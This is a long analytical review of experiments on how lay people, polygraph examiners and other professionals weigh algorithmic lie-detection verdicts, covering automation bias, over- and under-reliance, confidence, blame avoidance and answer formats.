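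Accuracy is another reason to doubt that the uninterested majority ignored the verdict. Participants were right 56% of the time when they always saw the verdict and 51% when they had to buy it. If the majority had ignored it, the two figures should have been the same. But a gap of that size would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so this is only a hint that some of the majority paid attention.

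It is also unclear why the buyers followed the verdicts so often. They may already have trusted algorithms, since participants who thought the classifier outperformed the average person, or themselves, were more likely to ask for its verdict. Paying, even 5p, may also have committed people to using what they had bought. Von Schenk and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest varying the price, starting from zero. Or asking for the verdict may have been enough to commit them, whatever the price.

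People who asked for the verdict but did not receive it accused 28% of the time, compared with 21% of those who did not ask, a difference that could be chance. A general readiness to accuse therefore cannot explain why 85% of buyers followed a "lie" verdict. But this comparison does not show whether the people who asked were more open to the classifier's advice. A researcher could test this by asking everyone whether they want the verdict and then showing it free of charge to a random selection, including some who said no.

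### Do people reject a confident accusation?

The buyers saw one of two verdicts, but not how confident the AI was. Loconte and colleagues added that information and concluded, in the words of their title, that "humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments."

Their 373 participants each judged ten accounts of past events, such as an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline at work. Each account appeared below a reason the writer might have had to lie, for example to get more money from an insurer. The researchers told half of the participants that the fictitious AI was right 54% of the time and the other half that it was right 89% of the time, and made its verdicts correct at about those rates.

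The AI's score appeared on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). Participants answered on a second slider with the same scale, initially set to zero. Loconte and colleagues subtracted the AI's score from each participant's answer to get the deviation. A positive deviation means the participant rated the account as more truthful than the AI did.

People deviated more from the model's score as its confidence rose, although the researchers had expected them to stay closer to the accurate model when it was more confident. For "lie" verdicts, the average deviation rose from 8 points when the accurate model's score was nearest the middle to 26 when it was most extreme. With the inaccurate model, it rose from 6 to about 40. Deviations from "truth" verdicts went in the opposite direction and also grew with confidence, but they were smaller. Across all confidence levels, the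 average deviation was about +19 for "lie" verdicts and −5 for "truth" verdicts.

However, a larger deviation from the AI's score doesn't necessarily mean that a participant rejects it more. Suppose a participant partly believes the AI and halves every score. Given a score of −45, she answers −22.5 and deviates by 22.5 points. Given −5, she answers −2.5 and deviates by 2.5 points. The stronger score makes her more certain of a lie, even though her deviation from it is nine times as large.

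Average answers are more informative than average deviations, so the next table estimates the answers by adding the published deviations to the middle of each range of scores. A negative average means participants leaned towards "lie".

| Distance of the AI's score from zero | Accurate model, "lie" | Accurate model, "truth" | Inaccurate model, "lie" | Inaccurate model, "truth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
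| Up to 9 | +3 | +13 | +1 | +11 |
| 10–19 | −3 | +19 | +1 | +15 |
| 20–29 | −10 | +21 | −3 | +14 |
| 30–39 | −9 | +26 | −7 | +22 |
| 40–50 | −19 | +30 | −6 | +22 |

Participants leaned most strongly towards "lie" when the accurate model was most confident that someone was lying. They discounted the accusation heavily, but on average they didn't reject it. Participants came closer to rejecting accusations only with the inaccurate model, whose most confident accusations had no more effect than its next most confident ones. That model was right 54% of the time, so it was sensible to ignore its extra confidence. The contrast between the two models is also fragile, because the statistical effect behind it disappeared when Loconte and colleagues put back the 120 people they had excluded, nearly all for failing attention checks.

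Halving doesn't fully explain the results either, because it would make deviations grow equally for both verdicts. Loconte and colleagues also measured the size of each deviation regardless of its direction. Between the lowest and highest confidence levels, it grew by about 13 points for "lie" verdicts but by less than 2 points for "truth" verdicts, an increase that could be due to chance.

A lean towards honesty, added to the discounting, would produce this pattern. For the accurate model, a simple formula comes within about four points of all ten averages in the table:

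answer ≈ 7 + 0.56 × score

The formula gives an answer of about −18 after a score of −45, a deviation of 27 points, and about +32 after a score of +45, a deviation of only 13. The deviation is larger after an accusation because the discount and the lean both move the answer away from the AI's score, while after a "truth" verdict they work in opposite directions and partly cancel out. For the inaccurate model, the lean is again about 7 points, but participants gave the score less weight, about 0.37.

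This result resembles the one from the paid verdicts, where people also started from a belief in honesty and then responded about equally to "lie" and "truth". But it describes only averages. The same line could come from everyone discounting the score by about half, or from some people adopting it entirely while others ignored it. Individual answers varied widely, so the second explanation is quite possible. The experiment also had no group without AI, so we don't know what these participants would have thought on their own.

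### Too much weight and too little

Loconte and colleagues also tested whether people's changes improved on the AI's judgments. Participants using the accurate model had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the model alone. Those using the inaccurate model had an AUC of 0.57, compared with 0.54 for that model alone, a difference too small to count as an improvement.

The fall in AUC from 0.90 to 0.76 is better evidence of harmful overruling than the deviations are. AUC depends only on how someone ranks the statements, so a participant who halved every score would deviate from the model but have the same AUC. For AUC to fall that far, participants must have rated many lies as more truthful than many truths, contrary to the model's ranking.

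Press coverage has presented these AUCs as percentages of correct answers. Setionago (2026), in *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors*, reports a detection rate of 76% for participants and 90% for the accurate model. The researchers' discussion also calls the figures "accuracy". The model's accuracy was almost equal to its AUC, because its scores were no more extreme when it was right than when it was wrong. But the participants' share of correct verdicts could be much lower than 76%. In the invented example of 100 lies and 100 truths, a judge with the same AUC was correct at most 69% of the time, and less often if they rarely accused anyone.

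Participants knew how accurate their model was, so we can compare the weight they gave it with the weight it deserved. Someone who starts at even odds and consults a model that is right 89% of the time should put the chance of honesty at 89% after "truth" and 11% after "lie", a gap of 78 points. Participants' average answers were only about 29 points apart. For the model that was right 54% of the time, the gap should have been 8 points but was about 20.

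On this reading, participants under-relied on the good model and over-relied on the poor one. The comparison treats the slider as a scale of probability, as the researchers intended, but participants may have used it more loosely. Their pay also did not depend on their answers. Still, the over-reliance on the poor model fits the definition of automation bias better than anything else in these experiments, because people knew that the AI was little better than chance and gave it more weight than it deserved.

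### The same answer, counted as agreement and as rejection

In the first experiment, people seem to ignore the machine. In the second, they seem to follow it selectively, and in the third, they seem to resist it more as its confidence rises. The results differ partly because of how the researchers measured reliance.

If the accurate model gives a score of −45 and a participant answers −18, Von Schenk and colleagues would count that as following a "lie" verdict, because both scores are on the same side of zero. Loconte and colleagues would record a deviation of 27 points. If the model gives −5 and she answers +4, she has overruled it by the first measure but deviated by only 9 points by the second. She therefore appears to follow confident accusations and overrule hesitant ones by the first measure, but to deviate most from the confident ones by the second. Agreement with the AI also differs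 from accuracy. Kleinberg and Verschuere's participants agreed with the machine on nearly half of the statements, yet they were right no more often than if they had guessed.

The form of the output probably matters too. More than half of Kleinberg and Verschuere's scores were within ten points of the middle, whereas Loconte and colleagues' scores were spread across the whole scale. If people give the score about half the weight in their answer, a score ten points from the middle moves that answer by about five points, which their own impression of the statement could easily outweigh. Kleinberg and Verschuere also gave no accuracy figure, so participants had little reason to take a score near the middle seriously. Nobody has varied these features within one experiment, so this explanation remains a guess. The second experiment gave only verdicts, so participants saw "lie" whether the call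 was close or clear.

The largest measured difference is between people who chose to buy the verdict and people who always saw it: 85% of the buyers accepted a "lie" verdict, compared with 40% of the others. A border officer whose tablet displays a result for every traveller is more like the people who always saw the verdict, while an investigator who decides to run a doubtful statement through the software is more like the buyers. None of the participants did either job, however.

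None of the three experiments recorded what participants thought of a statement before they saw the verdict. Where the researchers could estimate this, they had to use other people's answers. They could show that verdicts changed how often a group made accusations, but they could not identify anyone who had believed the writer and then made an accusation after seeing the verdict "lie".

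## Do trained examiners behave differently?

Studies of people who detect lies for a living are few and mostly old. In most of them, professionals often kept their own view when a system contradicted it, much as lay participants did. But polygraph examiners, unlike lay participants, tend to accuse too many people rather than too few when they read charts. Some of these studies recorded what examiners thought before the system gave its answer.

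### Officers and students with the same aid

Jensen, Lowry and colleagues (2010), in *Technology dominance in complex decision making*, had students and law enforcement professionals use a decision aid to judge recorded interviews in which the liars had a lot at stake. The experiment tested the theory of technology dominance, which holds that novices may let an expert system take over a decision because they have little basis for questioning it, while experienced users can weigh its advice against their own knowledge. The theory therefore predicts that a sophisticated aid works best for experienced users.

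The students relied on the aid more than the professionals did, as the theory predicts, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how they used it. The professionals gained no more from the aid than the students did. Both groups judged the interviews more accurately with it than without it.

The theory may have failed here because it depends on experience giving people knowledge they can use to check the advice. In lie detection, experience barely improves accuracy, so a professional may be more confident than a student but no better at spotting the aid's mistakes.

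Both groups often discounted the aid's recommendations. They could open an explanation when the aid contradicted them, but in many cases the professionals did not. An officer who skips the explanation cannot tell whether the aid is wrong or has detected something she missed.

*User experiences with an unobtrusive decision aid for deception detection* (2008) reports that novices who tested a similar prototype improved with it, but they too would have done better by following more of its recommendations. They consulted the system most often when they were unsure of their own judgment, which means that someone who is confident but wrong will rarely consult it.

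### Does contradiction feel like a threat?

An examiner who has spent years learning to spot liars may take a contrary verdict as an attack on her competence and dismiss it to defend herself. Elkins, Dunbar and colleagues (2013) tested this idea in *Are Users Threatened by Credibility Assessment Systems?*, with 134 members of the American Polygraph Association and 44 people from Frontex. Each participant judged whether someone was lying, and an expert system immediately contradicted the judgment.

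The test drew on self-affirmation theory. According to this theory, people want to see themselves as capable and decent overall, so a reminder of their worth in one part of life makes criticism in another easier to bear. In a typical experiment, people first write about a value that matters to them, such as family or friendship. Elkins and colleagues used an affirmation of this general kind, unrelated to lie detection, before the judgment. If examiners dismiss the system because they feel threatened, the affirmation should make them more willing to consider its advice on its merits.

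Reducing the supposed threat made examiners more objective towards the system, but no more accurate. Elkins and colleagues conclude from this that expert systems threaten human experts. The inference is indirect but reasonable.

The lack of any gain in accuracy is less surprising if the system contradicted whatever the examiner had just said, as it appears to have done. It would then have been right exactly when her first answer was wrong. Suppose examiners are right on 54% of their first answers, and the affirmation leads them to switch on 30% of answers, whether right or wrong. Their accuracy would fall to about 52%. To improve, they would have to switch more often when they were wrong, and being open-minded does not help them identify those cases. The affirmation may also have raised the examiners' trust in the system without changing their reliance on it.

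We can learn something from the experiment about why examiners resist the system, but not whether they should. A realistic system is sometimes right when the examiner is right, and resisting it could do more or less harm than it did here.

### Polygraph examiners and the computer's score

Polygraph examiners have had computer scoring for decades, but for most of that time nobody studied how it affected their decisions. Wygant (1999), in *Scoring in a Computer Age*, cites informal surveys in which most examiners scored everything by hand even when they also used a computer. He warned that examiners were unlikely to find research on how to resolve disagreements between hand and computer scores. He advised looking for a technical cause, such as distortion in the recording that the examiner had not removed. He also suggested that examiners who often disagree with the computer ask colleagues to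 review some of their cases.

Krapohl and Goodson (2015) still found no published work on the question, so they ran an experiment, reported in *Decision Accuracy for the Relevant-Irrelevant Screening Test*. Eleven licensed examiners from the Texas Department of Public Safety read the charts of 100 people who had applied for security jobs at an airport. Urine tests or other checks confirmed that half had lied about using marijuana in the previous 30 days. The other half had told the truth throughout. The examiners classed each case as deceptive, truthful or "no opinion".

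Three months later they received the same cases in a new order, this time with an algorithm's result on the first page. The instructions told them that the algorithm was as good as a competent examiner and that they were free to ignore it.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | No opinion | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners alone | 74% | 40% | 5% | 64% |
| Examiners shown the algorithm's result | 73% | 25% | 12% | 67% |
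| Algorithm alone | 68% | 14% | 15% | 70% |

"No opinion" counts as not correct in the last column. The rise from 64% to 67% could be due to chance, but every figure moved towards the algorithm's, and the false alarm rate moved more than halfway. Of the honest people the examiners no longer accused, they cleared a little over half and gave no opinion on the rest.

That looks like partial reliance, and considerably more than Kleinberg and Verschuere saw in lay participants who were free to overrule a machine. The evidence is weak, though. No control group read the charts twice without the algorithm, so practice or a change of mood might explain some of the shift. The most useful figures would be the rates of agreement with the algorithm in the second round, but the published ones are identical to the accuracy rates, almost certainly by mistake.

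Nine of the eleven examiners became more accurate in the second round. The two who became less accurate were the two who had done best alone, and the top scorer fell from 81% to 73%. The algorithm, which was right 70% of the time, may have moved everyone's accuracy closer to its own. But people with the highest scores in one round tend to score lower in the next anyway, partly because some of their success was luck.

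Working alone, these examiners called 57% of the cases deceptive when only 50% were, so they did not show truth bias. Krapohl and Goodson reanalysed earlier decisions by four experienced federal examiners, who were even more suspicious. They missed 12% of the liars but wrongly accused 53% of the honest people. Reading a chart is a different task from reading about a stranger's weekend plans, and screening tests are meant to catch as many liars as possible, with further questioning to clear the innocent. Even so, an examiner who leans towards suspicion will disagree with a verdict of "truth" more often than a lay participant would. The Department of Defense Polygraph Institute (1998) found that an algorithm regularly outperformed human scorers at identifying truthful people.

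Krapohl and Goodson then worked out what would have happened if the algorithm's result had stood wherever it gave one and the examiners' original judgments had settled only the other 15 cases. Accuracy would have been about 80%, against 67% when the examiners were free to weigh the algorithm's results themselves. For the four federal examiners, the same rule would have raised overall accuracy from 59% to 72%, which could be chance, but it would also have more than doubled the share of liars they cleared, to 25.5%. The algorithm's developers had built it with cases from the same research project, so it may do worse on new ones.

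### When the disagreement is the useful part

An examiner can combine her own reading with the computer's. In *Combining Human Analysis With Human or Computerized Analysis to Reduce Classification Errors*, Cushman and Horvath (2013) paired ten evaluators' decisions on 88 real polygraph examinations with the output of two commercial algorithms. If the human and the algorithm gave opposite answers, the combined result was inconclusive. If only the human was undecided, the combined result was the algorithm's answer.

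The evaluators alone were wrong in 13% of the cases they decided. Pairing them with the better algorithm, which was wrong 10% of the time, cut this to 5%, and pairing them with the worse one cut it to 11%, even though that algorithm was wrong 18% of the time. A less accurate algorithm can still help because it makes some different mistakes, and an evaluator and an algorithm that err on different cases seldom agree on a wrong answer. However, more people leave without a result and may need another test. The evaluators never saw the algorithms' answers, so the gain depends on their judgments staying independent.

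The American Polygraph Association's *Model Policy for Algorithm Use in Evidentiary Polygraph Examinations* (2024) covers tests intended as evidence in court. It requires the examiner to consider an algorithm's result but leaves the conclusion to her. If different analyses disagree, she should make reasonable efforts to find out why, for example by checking for unstable data.

An examiner who checks the recording only when the computer contradicts her will find reasons to discard those results and will miss faults in the results that agree with her.

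### Reading charts with the answer in mind

A computer's verdict can also change how an examiner interprets her own evidence. The closest research is on examiners' expectations. In *Clinical judgment and decision-making in CQT-polygraphy*, Ben-Shakhar argues that examiners start with a hypothesis about the person, based partly on background information.

In 1994, Ben-Shakhar, Eitan Elaad and Avital Ginton tested whether expectations affect how examiners score polygraph charts. Krapohl and Dutton describe the two experiments in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2018). Ten Israeli police examiners scored charts from real criminal cases after being told, falsely, either that the suspect had confessed or that someone else had. When the charts were ambiguous, the scores shifted towards what the examiners had been told, and experience made no difference.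 When the charts clearly pointed to guilt or innocence, the shift was too small to rule out chance.

Krapohl and Dutton found a stronger effect with 73 examiners and 15 sets of charts. They told some examiners that all the charts came from confirmed liars and the others that all came from people confirmed as truthful. The original examiner and a reviewer had both scored five of the cases as clearly truthful. On those five, 91% of decisions agreed with the original examiner when examiners expected truth, but only 51% did when they expected deception. Experience, which ranged from six months to 50 years, again made no measurable difference.

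Most examiners who departed from what a clear chart showed called it inconclusive. About half of the examiners never reversed the original examiner's conclusion, even though they believed they already knew the answer. An AI verdict is much weaker evidence than a confirmed confession, so it would probably sway fewer people.

A confession may be a good reason to believe that someone is guilty, but it isn't a reason to score his heart rate as more suspicious. An examiner who does that and then combines the score with the confession counts the same evidence twice. Examiners could double-count an algorithm's verdict in the same way. In Krapohl and Goodson's second round, the algorithm's result came before the charts in each file, so it may have changed what the examiners saw in the charts as well as how they weighed them.

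Expectations may matter less when the examiner meets the person. In *The role of prior expectations in polygraph examiners decisions* (Elaad, Ginton and Ben-Shakhar, 1998), seven experienced police examiners each tested four people suspected of cheating on an aptitude test. The researchers led each examiner to believe that two of the four were probably guilty, though all were innocent. The examiners' final judgments showed no relationship to these expectations. With only 28 tests, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and "probably guilty" is a weaker hint than a confession.

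### Two comparisons from outside lie detection

Studies of fingerprint examiners give better evidence of how people behave in real work. These examiners often start with a computer search that returns a ranked list of prints resembling the mark from a crime scene, each with a numerical score. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, slipped altered lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners, who did not know they were in a study. For each of the 160 marks, the true match could be first on the list, near the top, near the bottom, last or absent. The examiners had to compare every candidate with the mark.

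The true match's position in the list affected whether examiners missed it, especially when they compared the prints quickly. When they identified the wrong person, they tended to pick someone near the top of the list, even if the true match was further down. Changing the scores of the matching prints had no such effect. In automation bias terms, the wrong identifications are commission errors and the missed matches resemble omission errors.

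In ordinary casework the top candidate is more likely to be the right one, so it makes sense to give it some extra attention. But the decision should depend on the two prints, which the fingerprint examiner can see side by side. A border officer has no such comparison to make. She might rely on a computer more than the fingerprint examiners did, or less if she trusts her own impression of the traveller.

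Police officers given algorithmic advice behave more like the professionals in the lie detection studies. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that Dutch officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. They conclude that officers do not trust AI blindly, so officers can correct faulty recommendations, but a fair system is also less able to correct human bias.

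This kind of agreement doesn't change the examiner's decision, but it can still do harm. An examiner who wrongly suspects a traveller and then sees the system's verdict of "lie" may become more confident, stop asking questions and write a more damning report. Counting only changed decisions in an experiment would miss this harm.

*Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) proposes a model of how the official, the task and the organisation affect whether people in law enforcement rely on AI appropriately. In this model, people can cross-check a recommendation as well as follow or reject it. Most lie detection experiments gave people no way to cross-check, but examiners often can, for example by telephoning a hotel to confirm that someone stayed there.

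### What happens when the decision counts

None of the studies of lie detection observed examiners using a verdict under time pressure in cases with real consequences. The Texas examiners had 30 days to read their charts and could not harm anyone by misreading them. The officers who tried the decision aid were judging recordings. The fingerprint results are only weak evidence that haste makes people rely more on the computer, because the examiners chose how long to spend on each comparison and may have rushed the ones that looked easy.

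Real consequences could make examiners more or less likely to follow the AI's verdict. An officer who fears letting a smuggler through might act on every flag, while one who has to justify each search might ignore a flag she cannot explain.

Existing case files may not show whether trained examiners behave differently. Under American Polygraph Association policy, examiners should not have to report analyses that disagree with their conclusion, so the written reports could leave out the disagreements a researcher would need. To measure reliance, an agency would have to record the examiner's first judgment, the system's verdict and the final decision in every case, and later find out who had lied.

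The fingerprint experiment would be harder to repeat in lie detection, because planting false verdicts in live interviews could lead to honest people being searched or losing a job. An agency could instead withhold the verdict in a random share of cases and compare examiners' decisions with and without it. This would show how much the verdict changes their decisions, but the agency would also need to know who had lied to tell whether it improves them.

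## Why would someone follow a verdict they doubt?

An agency could measure how much the verdict changes examiners' decisions by withholding it at random, but it would still need to know why examiners follow the verdict to choose a remedy. An examiner who follows the software because she is too busy to check anything else needs more time, and one who follows it because she fears a reprimand needs different rules.

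An examiner may doubt the system because she thinks it is wrong one time in five, or doubt a particular verdict because she has spent an hour with the applicant and believes him. Most experiments measured doubt about the system, which someone can sincerely hold without seeing any reason to question the verdict in front of her.

### Doubting yourself more

An examiner may follow software she distrusts because she distrusts her own judgment even more. Lee and Moray proposed a model of this kind in 1992, after analysing how people operating an automated system responded to faults. In the model, the choice between automatic and manual control depends on operators' trust in the automatic controllers and on their confidence that they could do the job by hand. A follow-up in 1994 expressed the idea as a difference:

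reliance rises with (trust − self-confidence)

Suppose one examiner thinks that the software is right 55% of the time and that she is right 50% of the time. She tends to follow it because she thinks it is more accurate than she is. Her colleague puts the software at 80% and himself at 85%, so he tends to overrule it. A questionnaire about trust in the software would give him a much higher score than her, even though she relies on it more.

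The most direct evidence from lie detection comes from a study in which von Schenk and colleagues offered 1,020 participants a classifier's verdict for 5p. After making their judgments, participants answered questions about the classifier and about how guilty they would feel if they wrongly accused someone. The table compares participants at opposite ends of each scale.

| Belief | Difference in the chance of asking for the verdict |
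|---|---|
| The algorithm beats the average person | +28 points |
| The algorithm beats me | +19 points |
| The algorithm's accusations are often wrong | −16 points |
| The algorithm is accurate in general | −5 points (could be chance) |
| I would feel guilty about a wrong accusation | −1 point (could be chance) |

Few participants were at the extremes, so typical participants differed less. Overall, about 32% asked for the verdict. Participants who rated the algorithm one standard deviation higher relative to themselves were 4.7 percentage points more likely to ask.

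It seems odd that belief in the algorithm's general accuracy made no clear difference. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that people who thought it accurate were also convinced they could outperform it. But higher numbers on their scale mean that the algorithm is better, so the positive correlation they cite (0.21) would mean that people who thought it accurate also tended to think it was better than they were. A simpler explanation is that people learn little from an accuracy figure until they compare it with what they could do alone. The estimate for belief in accuracy is also too imprecise to rule out a positive effect of up to ten points.

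These answers are about asking for a verdict, not following one. Participants also gave them after deciding whether to ask, so some who had bought a verdict may have overstated its value.

Loconte and colleagues found that, once participants had the AI's verdict, those who thought they outperformed it tended to give answers further from its scores, with a correlation of 0.34. But few lay people seem to doubt themselves enough to defer much for this reason. Participants rated themselves against the AI from 1 (the algorithm is better) to 10 (I am better), and even those who knew that the AI was right 89% of the time gave an average of 5.95, slightly in their own favor.

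Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, found no sign that confident people are better at detecting lies. Their participants watched contestants on the game show *Golden Balls*, who almost always promise to split a prize with their opponent, and estimated the chance that each would try to steal all of it. Participants thought they had got 56.4% of their predictions right, but the true figure was 53.5%. How well people thought they had done was unrelated to how well they had done. If examiners are similar, the confident ones may overrule the software more readily without being any better at detecting lies.

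### When nobody looks at the gauges

Checking a verdict takes effort, and an examiner may accept the verdict instead of looking at anything else. The classic evidence comes from simulated flying. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

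There were 100 events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions six times. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, so they should have followed the instruments whenever the two disagreed. On average, they followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions and missed 2.4 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. People without the aid missed an average of 0.2 of those same six events.

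Participants made these errors even though they underrated the aid, estimating on average that its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. People can evidently follow a machine they consider fallible, even with better information on the same screen. It is less clear whether the participants who rated the aid lowest followed it less, because the report's table and text contradict each other on this point.

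Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, say that people without the aid outperformed those with it. That was true when the aid failed to announce an event, but over all 100 events, people with the aid responded correctly to about 89 and those without it to about 84. Taking the aid away would therefore have made overall performance worse.

Participants who followed a wrong instruction may have seen the gauge and disbelieved it, or may never have looked at it. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. The questions stated how reliable each source was. The students generally followed the more reliable source and showed no clear preference for the computer when the two were equally reliable.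 Responses to scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor also showed no general preference for the computer.

Skitka concludes that people in the simulator had failed to look at the gauges. This is plausible, but the questionnaire scenarios changed more than the visibility of the gauges, since people answering them also had no joystick to hold and no time pressure.

Participants did show a different bias, towards acting on a warning. When only one source called for a reactor shutdown, they chose to shut the reactor down about two thirds of the time, whether the warning came from the computer or the gauges. In the car scenario, they leaned towards stopping when the neighbourhood was safe but showed no preference when it was dangerous. A "lie" verdict also calls for action, so an examiner might follow it readily when it leads to one more question and resist it when it leads to a damning report.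 She might treat a colleague's warning the same way.

Higher workload should make people check less. Parasuraman and Riley list workload, trust and risk among the influences on how people use automation, but warn that these influences interact and that people differ too much for easy prediction. The simulator results don't fit a simple explanation based on overloaded attention. Participants with the aid followed the moving target no better than those without it, although they should have done better if the aid had freed them from watching the gauges. In a later experiment with 48 individuals and 48 pairs, adding a second crew member did not reduce errors either, though the co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve.

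The little evidence from lie detection suggests that people don't follow verdicts to save effort. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy showed some participants an algorithm's prediction, or flag, before a video and others the same flag afterwards. If people used the flag to save effort, those who saw it first should have spent less time on the video. They spent 36.5 seconds on average, against 38.2 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But none of the participants had a queue of travellers waiting. An examiner also has no gauge that is always right. Her nearest equivalent may be a telephone call to a hotel, which takes far longer than a glance at a screen and is easier to skip.

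### Seeing what the verdict predicts

A traveller who pauses before naming his hotel may be trying to remember it or making it up. An examiner who has already seen the verdict "lie" on her tablet may assume he is making it up, and then count the pause as independent evidence that he is lying.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that flags changed participants' predictions more when participants saw them before the video, although both groups thought the flags were about equally accurate. The difference appeared however accurate participants thought the flags were, including among those who thought they were often wrong. This is some of the best evidence from lie detection that a system can influence people more without them trusting it more.

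People who watched the video first may simply have kept the opinion they had already formed, so the result does not show that the early flag changed what participants saw in the contestants. A researcher could separate these explanations by asking participants to describe or rate the contestant's behaviour as well as predict the outcome.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers report an effect closer to a change in perception. In their airline-style simulations, the automation failed, and pilots describing their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. They may have misperceived the instruments at the time or added the cues later, when recalling what happened. The polygraph experiments in which examiners were told about a confession avoid this ambiguity, because the examiners had the charts in front of them as they scored.

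An examiner influenced in this way no longer doubts the verdict by the time she signs. She may still call the software unreliable and sincerely say that she made up her own mind.

### Which mistake is easier to defend?

Following the software may also protect the examiner from blame. If she clears someone it flagged and he turns out to be a smuggler, the record shows that she ignored a warning. If she instead follows a flag on someone honest, she can say that the software flagged him.

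Suppose she cares only about avoiding blame. Let p be her estimate of the chance that the person is lying, after taking the verdict into account. Let F be the blame for an error made by following the software, and O the blame for an error made by overruling it. After a "lie" verdict, signing "lie" exposes her to expected blame of (1 − p) × F, and signing "truth" exposes her to p × O. She is better off signing "lie" when:

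p > F / (F + O)

Suppose the AI's verdict is "lie" and an examiner wants to minimise the blame she can expect. If wrongly following the verdict and wrongly overruling it attract equal blame, she will sign "lie" when she thinks the chance that the applicant is lying is above 50%. If wrongly overruling it attracts three times as much blame, that threshold falls to 25%. She would then sign "lie" at 30%, even though she believes the applicant is probably honest. After a "truth" verdict, she would accuse him only if she put the chance above 75%. Fear of blame can therefore make her defer to either verdict without changing her beliefs.

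Examiners may feel more pressure to follow a "lie" verdict than a "truth" verdict, because wrongly accused travellers often cannot prove they told the truth. The agency may therefore never discover that error, whereas a liar who gets through may be caught later.

Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that people may use a lie detection algorithm to shift accountability for an accusation. Their data neither confirm nor refute this. Guilt did not predict who asked for the verdict, but guilt is not a measure of concern about being blamed by others. The participants were anonymous and had no supervisor, so overruling the classifier could not get them into trouble. They were also interested in whether the algorithm was better than they were, which suggests that shifting blame was not their only motive.

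The flight simulator results seem to offer stronger support, but they are ambiguous. Participants who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66. The question was about responsibility for monitoring, so they may have meant that the aid did the watching for them, which would support the effort explanation instead. They also answered after the session, when they may have been looking for a reason for what they had done.

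Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But attempts to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Accountability could also backfire, because an examiner who expects to be held accountable only for the cases in which she overruled the machine has good reason to stop overruling it.

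### Signing "lie" at 53%

An examiner who doesn't fear blame can still sign a verdict she partly disbelieves, because she can't record her doubt on a yes-or-no form.

Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that an applicant is lying, and she must sign either "lie" or "truth". If she considers the two possible errors equally bad, she signs "truth", and her suspicion disappears from the record. Now suppose she first sees a "lie" verdict from the weekend-plans classifier, which multiplies the odds of lying by about 1.7:

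- Odds before the verdict: 40 / 60 ≈ 0.67
- Odds after the verdict: 0.67 × 1.7 ≈ 1.14
- Chance of lying after the verdict: 1.14 / (1 + 1.14) ≈ 53%

She signs "lie". Her estimate has moved by 13 points, but the written decision has reversed. She still sees a 47% chance that the applicant is honest, so she would say she doubted the verdict if someone asked.

If the classifier works as well on her applicants as it did in testing, she gave its verdict the right weight and has not shown automation bias. A colleague who began at 20% would move to 30% and sign "truth". The software would have influenced him almost as much, but from the paperwork he would seem to have ignored it.

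The form therefore explains how an examiner can follow a verdict despite serious doubts, but only if she was already fairly suspicious. If she initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the person is lying, she should raise that to about 42% after this classifier says "lie". If she still signs "lie", she has given the verdict too much weight or is using a lower standard for accusing people, perhaps because she fears blame.

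Von Schenk and colleagues chose a yes-or-no answer partly because people in real life usually decide whether to accuse someone without putting a number on their suspicion. Some participants who switched after an unrequested "lie" verdict may already have been close to calling it a lie, but the experiment did not record how sure anyone was. Loconte and colleagues used a slider, which can show shifts too small to change a yes-or-no answer, but their task differed in so many other ways that comparing the two experiments does not isolate the effect of the answer format.

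The Texas polygraph examiners had a third option, "no opinion", and used it more often after seeing the algorithm's result. This would make sense if some of them doubted both the computer and themselves. Without that option, examiners with such doubts would have had to agree or disagree with the computer.

### Why people refuse to accuse

Other influences work against deference, and in the experiments with lay participants they often won.

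Loconte and colleagues use truth-default theory to suggest that even a confident accusation from the AI may not have been enough to make people suspicious. Their AI gave a number but no reasons, so participants had nothing to check in the statement. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it.

People may also suspect a lie and prefer not to say so. Von Schenk and colleagues point out that a false accusation stigmatises the accused and can harm the accuser, so people who know they are bad at spotting lies may find it safer to accuse nobody. In signal detection terms, they have a high criterion. If an examiner considers a false accusation four times as bad as a missed lie, she should accuse only when she puts the chance of lying above 80%. The weekend-plans classifier could then lead her to accuse only if she already put that chance at about 70% without it. The examiner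 who moved from 40% to 53% would still sign "truth".

Under the first explanation, people who believe by default will privately think that the writer is honest, whereas under the second, people who fear the consequences of an accusation may call a statement true while privately thinking that the writer is lying. In the experiment by Loconte and colleagues, participants tended to judge statements honest even though they had no information about any consequences for the writers and no financial stake in their own answers. This supports the default-belief explanation, though people may remain reluctant to accuse even when they have no reason to fear the consequences.

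The finding about guilt does little to show which explanation is right. From one end of the guilt scale to the other, the chance of asking for a verdict probably differed by no more than about ten percentage points in either direction. But opposing motives could be cancelling out. A person who dreads making a false accusation could ask for the verdict in the hope of avoiding one, or decline it because she doesn't intend to accuse anyone.

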